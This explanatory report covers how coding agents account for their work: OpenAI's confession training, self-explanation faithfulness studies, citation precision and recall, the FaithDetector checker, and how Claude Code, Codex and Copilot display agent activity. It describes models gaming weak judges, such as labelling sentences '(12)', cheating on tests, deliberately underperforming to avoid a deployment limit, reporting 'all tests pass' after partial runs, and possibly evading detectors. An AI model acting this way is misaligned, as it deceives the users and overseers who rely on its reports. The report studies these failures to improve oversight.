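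The methods so far leave the model unchanged and put rules around it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second, separate report after its answer. This confession has three parts:

- the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each of them
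- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a test and then admits it, it keeps whatever reward it got by cheating and also gets the honesty reward.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model wouldn't simply learn to deceive the second judge too. If a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the first judge 50% of the time, training favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also fool the second judge 50% of the time, but the truth is easy to tell and to verify because the model can point to the trick. If the second judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, training favours honesty in the confession.

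One experiment supports this argument. A model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both its answer and its confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Unlike many claims about software, however, word counts are easy to check once someone points to the sentence.

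Across OpenAI's tests, which tried to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all responses, including those where the model had nothing to confess. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of its responses, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

A good confession would help with the date test. "All tests should pass" is an obvious objective, so the model would have to report that it ran only 12 of the 40 tests. A vague confession should earn less reward in training because the judge scores completeness, but a false one loses reward only if the judge detects it. After training, the method doesn't compare confessions with the trajectory, so the user or another program would have to do that. OpenAI also found that most violations the model failed to confess came from genuine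 confusion, so the agent whose database fix never ran might have confessed to nothing.

Confessions therefore encourage supported claims about whether the model followed instructions, but they are weaker on motives. In one test, the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Even after training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced the model. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace. A confession can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

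OpenAI calls confession training a proof of concept. It changes the same model that writes the answers, so it could in principle affect their quality. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by using added parameters for the honest reporting, which stay switched off while the model does its main work.

### Training a model to explain its own behaviour

Without special training, models are poor at predicting what they will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models in general terms, asked how they would behave, and compared the answers with their actual behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04, close to zero, and the models understated their harmful behaviour.

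Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward faithful rationales directly. They insert a word into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. With "secretly" added, it might say that Jordan wants to take the credit. The reward is then:

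reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the word and the word changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

The data contain equal numbers of inserted words that did and didn't change the answer, so a model that mentions all of them, or none, is right only half the time. A vague explanation that leaves out an influential word gets no credit, and neither does one that attributes the answer to a word with no influence.

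Before training, the correlation between a word's influence on a model's answer and the model's mention of that word was near zero. After training, it was 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B, where 1 would mean that the model mentions exactly the words that changed its answers. Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. These models learned to detect the influence but often wrote that the word had no effect when asked to explain an answer, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

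The paper reports higher scores, up to 0.664, when the inserted text was a user's opinion instead of a random word. But those scores are identical to three decimals for the two kinds of training, which may be a copying error. Skill with one kind of insertion carried over weakly or not at all to the other. The researchers also determined each word's influence before training and didn't update it as the model changed, so part of the gain may come from shifts in the model's answers.

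Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. They had one model find surprising behaviour in another model's ordinary conversations, edit the prompt, and measure how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. It made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the parameters were called `a` and `b`, so the original names had misled it.

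They then trained two models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on types of conversation the training had not covered. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the results of edits, but misled strong ones because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Such explanations might also mislead developers.

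The evidence is mixed on whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. Karvonen and colleagues trained a second model on the same data about the first, and it predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. On other tasks, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also reports evidence of an advantage. When a model's behaviour drifted from the behaviour described in its training data, its predictions about itself changed with it.

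This kind of training comes closest to making rationales faithful, but none of these studies tested whether it works for the dozens of linked decisions in a coding session. It also does little to ensure that claims are supported, since a model could correctly name the comment that prompted its edit and still write, without evidence, that all tests pass. Reruns remain better evidence than the model's own explanation when a developer can afford them. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one behaviour at $1 to $2, though most of their cases were ordinary chat conversations, which are easier to repeat than coding sessions.

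## How can an agent cite evidence and sources for what it says?

A citation points from a claim to the lines that should support it. It can save a user from searching through fifty tool calls for one test result. But the cited lines can exist and still not establish the claim, so someone has to compare the two. Agents and the software around them cite three kinds of source.

| Source | Who makes the pointer | What a reader can check |
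|---|---|---|
| Files in the repository and command output | The model, in its report | Whether the lines support the claim |
| Outside documents | The model, if anyone | Whether the page covers the version in use |
| Public code that the output resembles | Software that searches an index | Whether the text matches |

### How Codex cited its work

When OpenAI released Codex as a cloud agent in May 2025, it promised in *Introducing Codex* (2025) that the agent would provide "verifiable evidence of its actions through citations of terminal logs and test outputs". A screenshot in the post shows a finished task with the cited terminal output open over it, which includes one passing test.

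The post also prints the standing instructions that the model received. If the model had read files or run commands, it had to add citations to its final message where relevant. A file citation gave the path from the top of the repository and the line numbers, such as `F:dates.py†L41-L47`. A terminal citation gave the identifier of a stored piece of output and the lines within it. The instructions also set rules for choosing what to cite:

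- The line numbers must be correct, and the lines must be directly relevant to the word or clause before the citation.
- The model must not cite empty lines, earlier diffs and comments, or commit identifiers.
- When the model reports on a pull request, it should cite files for the changes and terminal output for the tests.
- When it answers a question about the code, it should cite terminal output only if it needed a command to verify the answer, for example to count lines.

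The instructions called for citations in the closing message but not in the pull-request description. The person who set the task could therefore follow a link to the test output, but a reviewer reading the description on GitHub had no link there.

OpenAI (2025) said in a system card addendum that it had trained Codex to provide this evidence so that users could validate its work. In the launch post, OpenAI didn't report how often the cited lines supported the claims, and it told users to review all generated code themselves.

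Codex now exists in several versions, and it isn't clear that all of them still cite this way. *Codex system prompt* (2025), an unofficial copy dated 16 September 2025, still contains the citation instructions, but the command-line version has shipped with different rules. Tech Dev Notes, a website that tracks software releases, reproduces a prompt from an August 2026 release. It tells the model to refer to files by path and starting line, such as `src/app.ts:42`, and not to give line ranges. It has no format for citing command output, and instead tells the model to relay the important details or summarise the key lines. The user would then have only the model's description of a test result, which is where the date-test report went wrong.

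OpenAI wrote that prompt for GPT-5-Codex, an older model, so newer models may behave differently. A missing instruction also doesn't prove that the model never cites output. OpenAI (2025) explains in its prompting advice that many good practices are built into GPT-5-Codex and no longer need a prompt.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

Suppose the date-test agent had added citations to its original report, and that `invoices.py` is the one file it read that calls `parse_date`:

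> I changed `parse_date` to accept two-digit years (`dates.py`, lines 41–47). The missing format caused the failure (`dates.py`, line 44). All tests pass (terminal output, line 9). No other behaviour changed (`invoices.py`, line 18).

All four citations lead to real lines, but only the first supports its claim.

| Claim | What the reader finds | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| It changed `parse_date` to accept two-digit years | The new code for two-digit years | Yes |
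| The missing format was the cause of the failure | One line of the same code | No, it shows the fix and not the original error |
| All tests pass | "12 passed" | No, the project has 40 tests |
| No other behaviour changed | One call to `parse_date` | No, other files may call it too |

The third citation is still useful because a reader who knows that the project has 40 tests can immediately see the problem, which wasn't visible in the original report. But other readers may trust the claim more because it has a link.

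A better report would limit each claim to what the cited lines show:

> I changed `parse_date` to accept two-digit years (`dates.py`, lines 41–47). It reads 00–68 as 2000–2068 and 69–99 as 1969–1999 (`dates.py`, lines 44–46). The test that failed now passes, as do 11 others (terminal output, lines 3–9). I did not run the other 28 tests.

The last sentence has no citation because no single line records something that didn't happen. An agent can support some negative claims by citing a search. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), a survey of research agents, required any finding that a repository lacked a feature to state which version was searched, which files and patterns the search covered, and that it returned nothing. The date-test agent could run `grep -rn "parse_date" .`, which lists every line containing the function's name, and cite the output in a claim about which files call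 it.

Yang and colleagues describe a real session where a citation would have helped only partly. An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered the output to keep only lines with the word "Checked". The filtered output was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this summary alongside errors. If the agent had cited the line, a careful reader might have noticed that it shows only that the check ran. But the filter would have removed any error messages from the stored output, so the reader couldn't have found them by following the citation.

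An agent can also name the wrong source. In another session, a user gave the agent HTML from a web page, and the agent said it came from a component called `ModelSelectCard`. The HTML matched separate code in `providers.js`. Checking that the named component exists would probably not have caught this mistake.

Yang and colleagues propose that whenever an agent claims that something is complete or works, it should name the version it is referring to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and anything still unverified. They haven't tested whether such reports help users make better decisions.

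### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a report's citations work:

- **Citation precision** = citations that support their claim / all citations
- **Citation recall** = claims that their citations support / all claims that need support

Low precision means many links waste the reader's time or give false assurance. Low recall means the reader has to look elsewhere for evidence for many claims. The table compares three versions of the original date-test report, each with the same four claims.

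| Version | Citations | Supporting citations | Precision | Claims supported by citations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One citation per claim, as above | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| A citation for the first claim only | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| The agent runs all 40 tests, cites the passing result, and adds four irrelevant lines | 8 | 2 | 25% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The second version has perfect precision because the agent dropped three bad citations, but the claims are no better supported. The third has the same precision as the first but twice the recall, so a developer who looked only at precision would miss the improvement.

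Citation recall is stricter than the share of supported claims discussed earlier. If the agent ran all 40 tests and they passed, but it cited the wrong line of output, the trajectory would support the claim "all tests pass" but the citation would not.

### Answers about code with citations to lines

It is easier to study citations when an agent answers questions about existing code, because the code doesn't change during the work. Arafat (2025), in *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, built a system that answers such questions with a file name and a range of lines. It works in four steps:

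1. The system searches the repository for relevant passages, both by keyword and by similarity of meaning.
2. It follows import statements, in which one file declares that it uses another, to find related files.
3. A language model receives the best passages and writes a cited answer.
4. Software checks whether each cited range overlaps a passage that the model received.

The search in step 1 combines two scores, each scaled from 0 to 1:

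score = 0.45 × keyword score + 0.55 × meaning score

For example, one question was where a web framework creates a redirect for addresses with a missing slash. The file with the right function scored 0.89 for keywords and 0.76 for meaning, for a combined score of 0.82. A helper file scored 0.94 for meaning but only 0.34 for keywords, for a combined score of 0.67. The combined score put the right file first, whereas a search by meaning alone would have ranked the helper above it.

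The check in step 4 tests whether the cited lines overlap the lines the model received. If the model received lines c to d of a file and cites lines a to b, the citation passes when a ≤ d and c ≤ b. This catches invented files and impossible line numbers. Arafat gives an example of each from models that answered without the system. ChatGPT cited a file called `auth/validator.py` that didn't exist, and Code Llama cited lines 800–850 of a file that ended at line 664.

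But a citation can pass this check without supporting the answer. If the model received lines 40–60 and cites lines 60–400, the citation passes because both ranges include line 60. The check also can't detect missing evidence. In a third example, Mistral cited the code that directs web requests but left out the file that defines the relevant error, and its citations could still have passed. The system relies on step 2 to find such files, and following imports raised the share of multi-file questions with complete evidence from 58% to 82%.

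Arafat reports "92% citation accuracy", compared with 78% for search by meaning alone and 74% for keywords alone. This is the share of answers with at least one citation that passed the overlap check, so it is neither precision nor recall as defined above. In about a third of those answers, the model gave no citation and software added one for the highest-ranked passage. That passage may be relevant, but nothing shows that the model relied on it. The test used 180 questions about 30 Python projects and six small models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so current agents may perform very differently.

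Newer benchmarks include more evidence in the reference answers that evaluators use to judge a model's answers. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) used Claude Code to write reference answers with file paths and line ranges for their claims. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) requires at least three pieces of evidence from the code, including facts missing from the documentation, so that a model can't do well just by remembering the documentation. *RepoProbe* (2026) starts from answers that developers accepted and grades new answers against a weighted checklist. An answer could contain the expected facts and still cite the wrong lines, so a good score doesn't show that its citations are correct.

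Line numbers can also change when someone edits the file. If a developer adds ten lines at the top of `dates.py`, a citation to line 44 will point to different code. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* avoided this by tying each citation to a saved version of the repository. It then tested whether its 3,547 citations pointed to lines that existed. Of these, 3,306 (93%) did, 132 named a file without a line number, 102 had a path that didn't exist in that version, and 7 pointed past the end of the file. This test didn't check whether the cited lines supported the claims. For findings that affected its main results, the survey also compared the finding with a fact quoted directly from the repository or paper.

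*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker for agents' work that combines both kinds of test. Before it considers a claim, it rejects any proposed evidence that lacks a usable pointer. Software then checks what it can, such as whether a file exists and has the right type. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate faithfulness checker. For example, software can reject a false pointer to a test log, but the faithfulness checker must judge whether "12 passed" supports "all tests pass".

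### FaithDetector

An agent that overstates its results may also choose bad citations, so a second system can search the trajectory for evidence after the agent writes its report. Yang and colleagues built one, called FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, without the user's later complaints. It extracts the checkable claims, compares each with the trajectory, and returns a verdict with excerpts, evidence and a reason. Its checks follow the four categories of error the researchers found in earlier sessions.

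They compared it with a simpler method that used the same model and records. In the simpler method, the model could search the trajectory but was asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unsupported claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unsupported claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
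| F1 on unsupported claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on supported claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Recall here is the share of unsupported claims that the method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, giving both groups equal weight even though about four in five claims were supported.

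Going by the percentages, FaithDetector caught about 421 of 484 unsupported claims and raised 42 false alarms, or roughly one for every ten reports. The simple request caught about 289, with 78 false alarms. In one report that only FaithDetector flagged, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The code had a "Load more" button instead.

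One of the false alarms was the `package-lock.json` claim discussed earlier, which the annotators had accepted. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent never looked for the file. A developer who wants direct evidence for every claim might want this one flagged.

Yang and colleagues built the detector, wrote the labelling rules and labelled the claims themselves, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. If they misunderstood some kind of claim, the detector may make the same mistake and be scored as correct. The score also depends only on whether the detector flagged the right claims, so it doesn't show how often the returned excerpts support the verdicts. Testing the detector on sessions from company repositories, with labels from another team, would address the problem of shared errors and show whether the results hold outside public projects.

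Yang and colleagues recommend the detector as an aid to reviewers. It could also check the agent's report before the user sees it, so that the agent can correct a false claim such as "all tests pass". But they warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

### Do agents record which documents they relied on?

When an agent explains how a tool or library behaves, the evidence may be outside the repository. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents conceded 339 claims to users, and 17 of these stated a wrong technical rule, such as one about what a tool prints. A link to the documentation for their installed version could have helped the users check such rules.

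A useful citation to a document would name the page, the passage, the software version and the date the agent read it, since web pages change. If the date-test agent took its cutoff for two-digit years from Python's documentation, citing that page would show the user that the cutoff is a common convention, but not that it suits a database of birth dates.

It is unclear how often agents record these details. The May 2025 instructions for Codex allowed citations only to files and terminal output. This suited the original product, which had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI added internet access on 3 June 2025, but the September copy of the instructions still describes only those two kinds of citation. An agent could download a page with a command and cite the output, which would at least preserve the text it read.

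The trajectory may include sources that the report leaves out. If the agent opens a page through a tool call, the harness can store the address and the returned text, so a reader could find the page even if the agent never cites it. But the software version will be missing unless it appears in the address or the text, and if the tool returns only a summary of the page, the original wording will be missing too.

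Sometimes the agent hasn't read any web page about the library it describes. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* states that the agent runs with network access off by default, although an agent may also have a separate search tool. A model describing a library from its training has no particular page to cite, and any link it writes from memory could be as wrong as the invented `auth/validator.py`. The installed library can be a better source because the agent can read its code and record the exact version. However, the 2025 Codex format has no obvious way to cite code outside the repository, because file paths start from the repository's top folder.

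### Matching against public code

Some coding tools also point to public code that resembles what the model wrote, mainly so that developers can check its licence. Software, not the model, finds these references by comparing text.

GitHub introduced a filter in June 2022 that could block Copilot's suggestions if they contained at least 150 characters matching public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. When the filter blocked a suggestion, the developer learned nothing about the match. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) announced plans to list similar code so that developers could sort it by licence or date.

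Copilot's current code referencing compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public repositories on GitHub. GitHub says it refreshes the index every few months. When a developer accepts a matching suggestion in an editor, Copilot logs the addresses of the matching files and any licence it finds. It doesn't check code the developer wrote or suggestions the developer changed. According to GitHub, typically less than 1% of suggestions match.

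GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that code referencing also covers the agent that works on its own. The agent's session log highlights matching code and links to the original. However, the setting that blocks matching suggestions doesn't apply to the agent, so an organisation that chose "Block" may still receive matching code. The notice appears in the session log, which reviewers may never open.

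Amazon offers a similar reference tracker in Amazon Q, its coding assistant. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described a tool in an earlier version, CodeWhisperer, that detects whether a suggestion "might resemble open-source training data". The tracker gives the repository's address, the file and the licence. AWS's *Using code references* explains how to view the reference log, but not how the software finds a match or how long a match must be. References are on by default in most supported editors. In Kiro, a newer AWS coding tool, they are off by default, according to Kiro's *Code references*.

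The documentation for both Amazon products says that a suggestion may be "similar to" public code, then describes the reference as the source that the tool "used to generate" the suggestion. The second claim is much stronger, and a text match can't establish it.

A match with public code doesn't show where the model got its suggestion. GitHub's sample logs use FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program prints numbers but replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. In one log, a single suggestion matches two repositories, one under the GPL-3.0 licence and one with no licence found. The model may have memorised one of those files or another copy of it, or it may have produced the usual solution to a common exercise. The match would look the same in each case. A matching file might even be newer than the model's training data, in which case the model couldn't have learned from it.

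A missing match doesn't prove that the code is original. The source might be in a private repository, outside GitHub, or too new for the index. The model might also have changed the code enough that it no longer matches.

The trajectory is better evidence of copying if it shows that the agent downloaded the matching file during the session and then wrote the same code. Without such a record, copying is more likely if the match is long and includes the same unusual comments or spelling mistakes than if it is only a standard loop. The developer may still have to decide how to handle the licence without knowing where the code came from, and can add an attribution or replace the code.

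## What do current coding tools show their users, and what do they leave out?

By default, current coding tools show the changes to the code and the agent's closing message. To see which files the agent read, a command's full output or the agent's reasoning, users often have to change a setting, press a key or open a log.

### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot

| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot's agent |
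|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | By default, a count such as "Read 3 files". Verbose mode adds the names | Visible in the commands that read them | Entries in the session log, which the reader expands |
| Commands and output | Shortened by default. Verbose mode or a key press shows more | Commands beside short progress lines | Labels such as "View repository", which expand to the command and result |
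| Reasoning | Nothing by default in interactive sessions. A setting turns on summaries | A summary. The full trace stays encrypted | A short "thought" with some steps |
| Plan before action | Only in plan mode | Only in plan mode (`/plan` or Shift+Tab) | A checklist in the pull request, without asking |
| Account of changes | Closing message, plus a one-line recap when the user returns after a few minutes | Closing message. The app's diff panel opens on request | Pull-request description above the diff |
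| Log | A text file on the user's machine, kept for 30 days by default | Audit logs for Enterprise and Edu customers | A session log, abridged on the website |

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a plan mode in which Codex gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it implements anything. In the date test, it could ask whether "68" means 1968 or 2068. But OpenAI recommends this mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. A single failing test doesn't look like such a task, so a user who follows that advice would probably skip plan mode and never get the question.

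Codex users can also ask for a more detailed report. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the user tells the agent to run the smallest relevant test suite after a fix, then report the commands and results. The date-test agent might still run only 12 tests, but its user would learn which ones. A team can put this instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file that Codex loads automatically. The file changes the model's instructions but not what the harness displays, so the model can still fail to follow the instruction.

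Copilot's checklist is the most visible of the three plans because reviewers see it at the top of the pull request, but it can mislead them if the agent stops early.

Google's Antigravity, a code editor built around agents, presents an agent's work as "artifacts". When Google launched it in November 2025, these included task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and recordings of the agent using a browser, and users could comment on them. A model writes the plans, while software captures the recordings. In Transluce's study, an agent listed a menu link as "Verified working". A recording would have exposed this, because it would have ended at the login page. But recordings cover only what the agent did in the browser, so one wouldn't help with the date test.

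Cline, an open-source agent for code editors, added a command in late 2025 that has a model write comments beside the lines of a diff. A comment could point out that the new code reads the two-digit years 00–68 as 2000–2068, which a reader might otherwise miss. But the comment would describe the finished code, so it would be weak evidence of why the agent chose that cutoff, and it couldn't show that 28 tests never ran.

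Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In a discussion of Claude Code in February 2026, one user called Cursor slow and memory-intensive but said it gave a real sense of what was going on. This is one person's impression, and the products may have changed since.

### "Read 3 files"

Before version 2.1.20, Claude Code's terminal listed the files that the agent read and the patterns it searched for. *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash* (WXLCKNO) reports that the new version replaced these with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Users complained that they were paying $200 a month for a tool that hid its operations. Several opened GitHub issues asking for the file names back, or at least for a switch to show them.

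For the date test, the old display would have listed `dates.py`, the test file and `invoices.py`. A developer who knew that the payroll code also calls `parse_date` could have seen from this list that the agent hadn't opened the payroll code. The developer can't tell that from "Read 3 files".

The argument continued on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied to the complaints. One critic, the chief technology officer of a company with a large codebase, said that files that contain the word "payment" may belong to quite different parts of the business, and that an agent started in the wrong part about once a day. This user wanted to check the file names in the first three seconds, then switch to another session. Another user watched the names in order to interrupt and add context, which saved thousands of tokens. Others asked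 what they were supposed to do with a count, and one thought a spinning progress symbol would be just as useful.

These users wanted to steer the agent while it worked. A closing report with perfect citations would have reached them too late.

The change was worse for a user who relied on a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, because they could not skim a long list and had to hear every line in order. The old display had been workable, but the new one either hid file names or showed them along with subagent transcripts, reasoning and entire files. The user asked for an on/off setting that would show only paths and search patterns.

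### Anthropic's defence of the shorter display

Cherny argued that the display had to change because the agent now ran for much longer. When Claude Code first came out, he wrote, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Longer runs produce more tool calls, and users had told Anthropic that the output was overwhelming. They wanted to pick out what mattered to them, such as particular tool calls and file edits. A terminal also has little space, one font size and, in some cases, very slow rendering.

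Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, but staff who build a coding agent may need less information about its behaviour than their customers do. Cherny said that most users preferred the new display but that it had "missed the mark" for some. He gave no figures, and at least one commenter found the claim hard to believe. Still, some users did want to see less. One asked for an option to hide all the code and show only summaries, plans, decisions and questions.

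Cat Wu, also at Anthropic, similarly recalled in an interview with the developer Simon Willison that users of the early product had to closely monitor everything Claude Code tried to do. That need may have shrunk, but it hasn't gone away. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, and they can't interrupt well if they don't know what the agent is reading.

The argument about screen space is strong when a run reads hundreds of files. It is weak when a run reads only three, since three file names take up little more room than "Read 3 files". A display could list the first few names and collapse the rest. Commenters also disputed the point about slow terminals. They said terminals had handled large amounts of text for decades, and blamed the slowness on the way Claude Code draws its interface.

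Cherny expected future models to justify hiding more from users, but added, "I don't think we're there yet."

### What changed after the complaints

Anthropic kept the short display as the default and changed verbose mode instead. This mode had shown far more than file names, which is why many critics had rejected it as an answer. After several rounds of changes, Cherny described three levels:

- The default view gives counts.
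- Verbose mode adds file paths.
- Ctrl+O opens a more detailed view with the model's thinking, the output of subagents, and the output of hooks, which are commands that users set to run at certain points in a session.

A user in the discussion said that verbose mode worked this way as of version 2.1.39, and that it also showed search patterns and a token count. If so, it came close to what most of the critics had asked for. Many of them didn't realise this, because they remembered the old verbose mode and the name hadn't changed. Cherny agreed that Anthropic probably should have renamed it. The change also affected people who had been happy with the old mode. One had scripts that used its output for logging and expected to have to rebuild the logging.

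One user found that the detailed view, opened with Ctrl+O, showed only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest required pressing another key. Cherny said that the view had once shown everything, but that long output made some terminals stutter. He promised to show more messages.

Several users suggested letting people set the level of detail separately for each kind of event, as developers do in logging software. A user could then display every file name but no file contents, or all the reasoning but none of the subagents' output. This would suit the screen-reader user and the chief technology officer without giving everyone else a longer display. But it would also add settings, and Cherny had said he wanted to avoid overly specific ones.

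Verbose mode has since become easier to turn on. According to Anthropic's settings guide, users can type `/config verbose=true` from version 2.1.181 onward. Exactly what the mode now includes is less clear. *Claude Code Configuration*, one user's notes from August 2026, describes it as showing full command output and lists it as off by default.

### Thinking summaries disappear from the screen

Anthropic then turned thinking summaries "off by default in interactive sessions" (*Week 14 · March 30*, 2026). These summaries had let users read a shortened version of the model's reasoning as it worked. Users can bring them back by adding `"showThinkingSummaries": true` to their settings file.

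The change may have reached some users earlier. The weekly summary covers versions 2.1.86 to 2.1.91, but the notes in *Claude Code Configuration* list the change under version 2.1.69. The name of the underlying switch also contains the date 12 February 2026.

In April, Cherny explained that Claude Code hides the thinking because most people don't look at it. Hiding it also makes responses faster, because the service doesn't have to write a summary. He stressed that the model thinks as before and only the interface is different.

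Cherny was replying to a user who had analysed Claude Code's stored transcripts and concluded that the model's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. He pointed out that transcripts contain no thinking when the display is off, so someone analysing them could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. But he also listed two real changes. On 9 February, Claude Opus 4.6 began setting the length of its own thinking, and on 3 March Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. Only the first change came early enough to explain a drop by late February.

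Some users noticed worse results while the product was changing in several ways at once, and the hidden summaries made it harder for them to work out the cause. One commenter learned of the lower default only after losing about a day to poor output. Cherny said Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box.

Users who read the summaries did so for practical reasons. One often saw the model write that it needed to look at several things and then not look at them, and took this as a signal to interrupt. Another had a program that stopped the agent whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared in its thinking and told it to make the correct fix instead. A third used the thinking to spot instructions missing from the original request.

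These uses don't require the thinking to faithfully describe what drives the model. If the date-test agent wrote "the user doesn't say which century, so I'll pick a cutoff", its user could supply the answer at once, even if other cues also influenced the edit. The thinking can also mislead users. One commenter had often seen Claude write confused, off-track passages and then take the right action, so a user who stopped the agent at each such passage would interrupt good work.

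By May, the business press was reporting on customers' doubts about Anthropic more generally. Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, opens with Anthropic's Mythos model and how hard it had become to meet the company's chief executive. That opening doesn't concern the display in Claude Code, and the headline is not evidence that hidden thinking caused the unease.

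The summaries appear to have stayed off by default. *Claude Code Configuration* still listed them as hidden in August 2026. A user-maintained settings table, *add viewMode setting, 5 new env vars, fix teammateMode default*, also gives the default as off. The table includes a newer option that sets the start-up view to "default", "verbose" or "focus".

### Why don't the makers show the full trace?

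Concern about speed can't explain why users don't get the full reasoning trace. One user pointed out to Cherny that showing the original text would cause no delay, because it wouldn't need to be summarized. Nobody from Anthropic answered this point in the discussion of his post.

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning trace as reasons for hiding the trace from users. The monitoring reason is about safety, because a model trained to keep its reasoning polite and acceptable may learn to leave out the bad intentions that a monitor needs to see. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the trace free of such training, and it didn't want to show users text that it hadn't trained to be acceptable.

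This argument supports hiding some traces from users, but hiding them leaves the monitoring to the company. A customer whose agent has deleted a database can't read the trace to find out what happened. Despite the risk, OpenAI doesn't hide every trace. Anyone who runs its open-weight model gpt-oss can read the full reasoning.

Several commenters assumed that Anthropic's real motive was to stop competitors from training their own models on the traces, a practice called distillation. That is a plausible reason for withholding full traces, but Cherny didn't give it. It also doesn't explain well why the summaries are off by default, since any user, including a competitor, can restore them with one line in a settings file.

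Another commenter suggested that Anthropic hides the thinking because the company's own hint experiment found it unfaithful. Cherny didn't mention this reason either. The suggestion raised the question of why anyone would want to copy the text if it doesn't describe the model's real reasoning. Another user replied that writing out reasoning improves a model's answers even when it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached them. So a trace can be valuable to a competitor even if it is a poor explanation for a user.

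Readability is a good reason to show a summary first, but a maker could still let users open the full text with a key press, as Claude Code does with other details. Of the reasons given here, only competition and safety count against offering the full text.

### What happens when the user looks later

A short display matters less if the user can look up the details afterwards. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, but the transcript doesn't include hidden thinking. According to Anthropic's settings guide, Claude Code also deletes session files older than 30 days when it starts, unless the user changes the period. Another setting stops it from saving transcripts at all. If a customer reports a wrong birth date six weeks after the date-test fix, the record of the 12 tests may be gone.

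Bugs can also destroy records. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 lists a fix for a bug that silently overwrote session transcripts when a session moved to a folder that already held a transcript with the same identifier.

Subagents are harder to follow than the main agent. Remote Control, a feature for connecting to a running session, shows a foreground subagent's tool calls and results live. For background subagents, which are the default, it shows only their status, so the user can see that a subagent is running but can't follow the commands it runs.

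More recent versions fill some of these gaps. Anthropic (2026) listed the following changes in its release notes for late October and early November:

- The task list now includes finished subagents, so a user can reopen one and send it a message even after a restart.
- A notice appears when the automatic check on risky actions gives no answer about a subagent's tool call. Before this, the main view showed nothing.
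- When a user wants to approve an action that Claude Code recently blocked, it refuses if the user can't read the whole call, for example because the terminal window is too short.

The last change ensures that users can see the whole command before they approve it, although they may still not read it. Without this change, the dangerous part of a long command can be hidden below the edge of the window, and a user may approve it without seeing that part.

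### The date test on the screen

The table shows what a Claude Code user could learn about the date test, judged by five of the standards for a good explanation. We assume that the agent wrote the original four-claim report and that the short view includes the last line of the test output.

| Standard | Without asking | With a setting or key press | Not on any screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | "12 passed" | The full test output | That the project has 40 tests |
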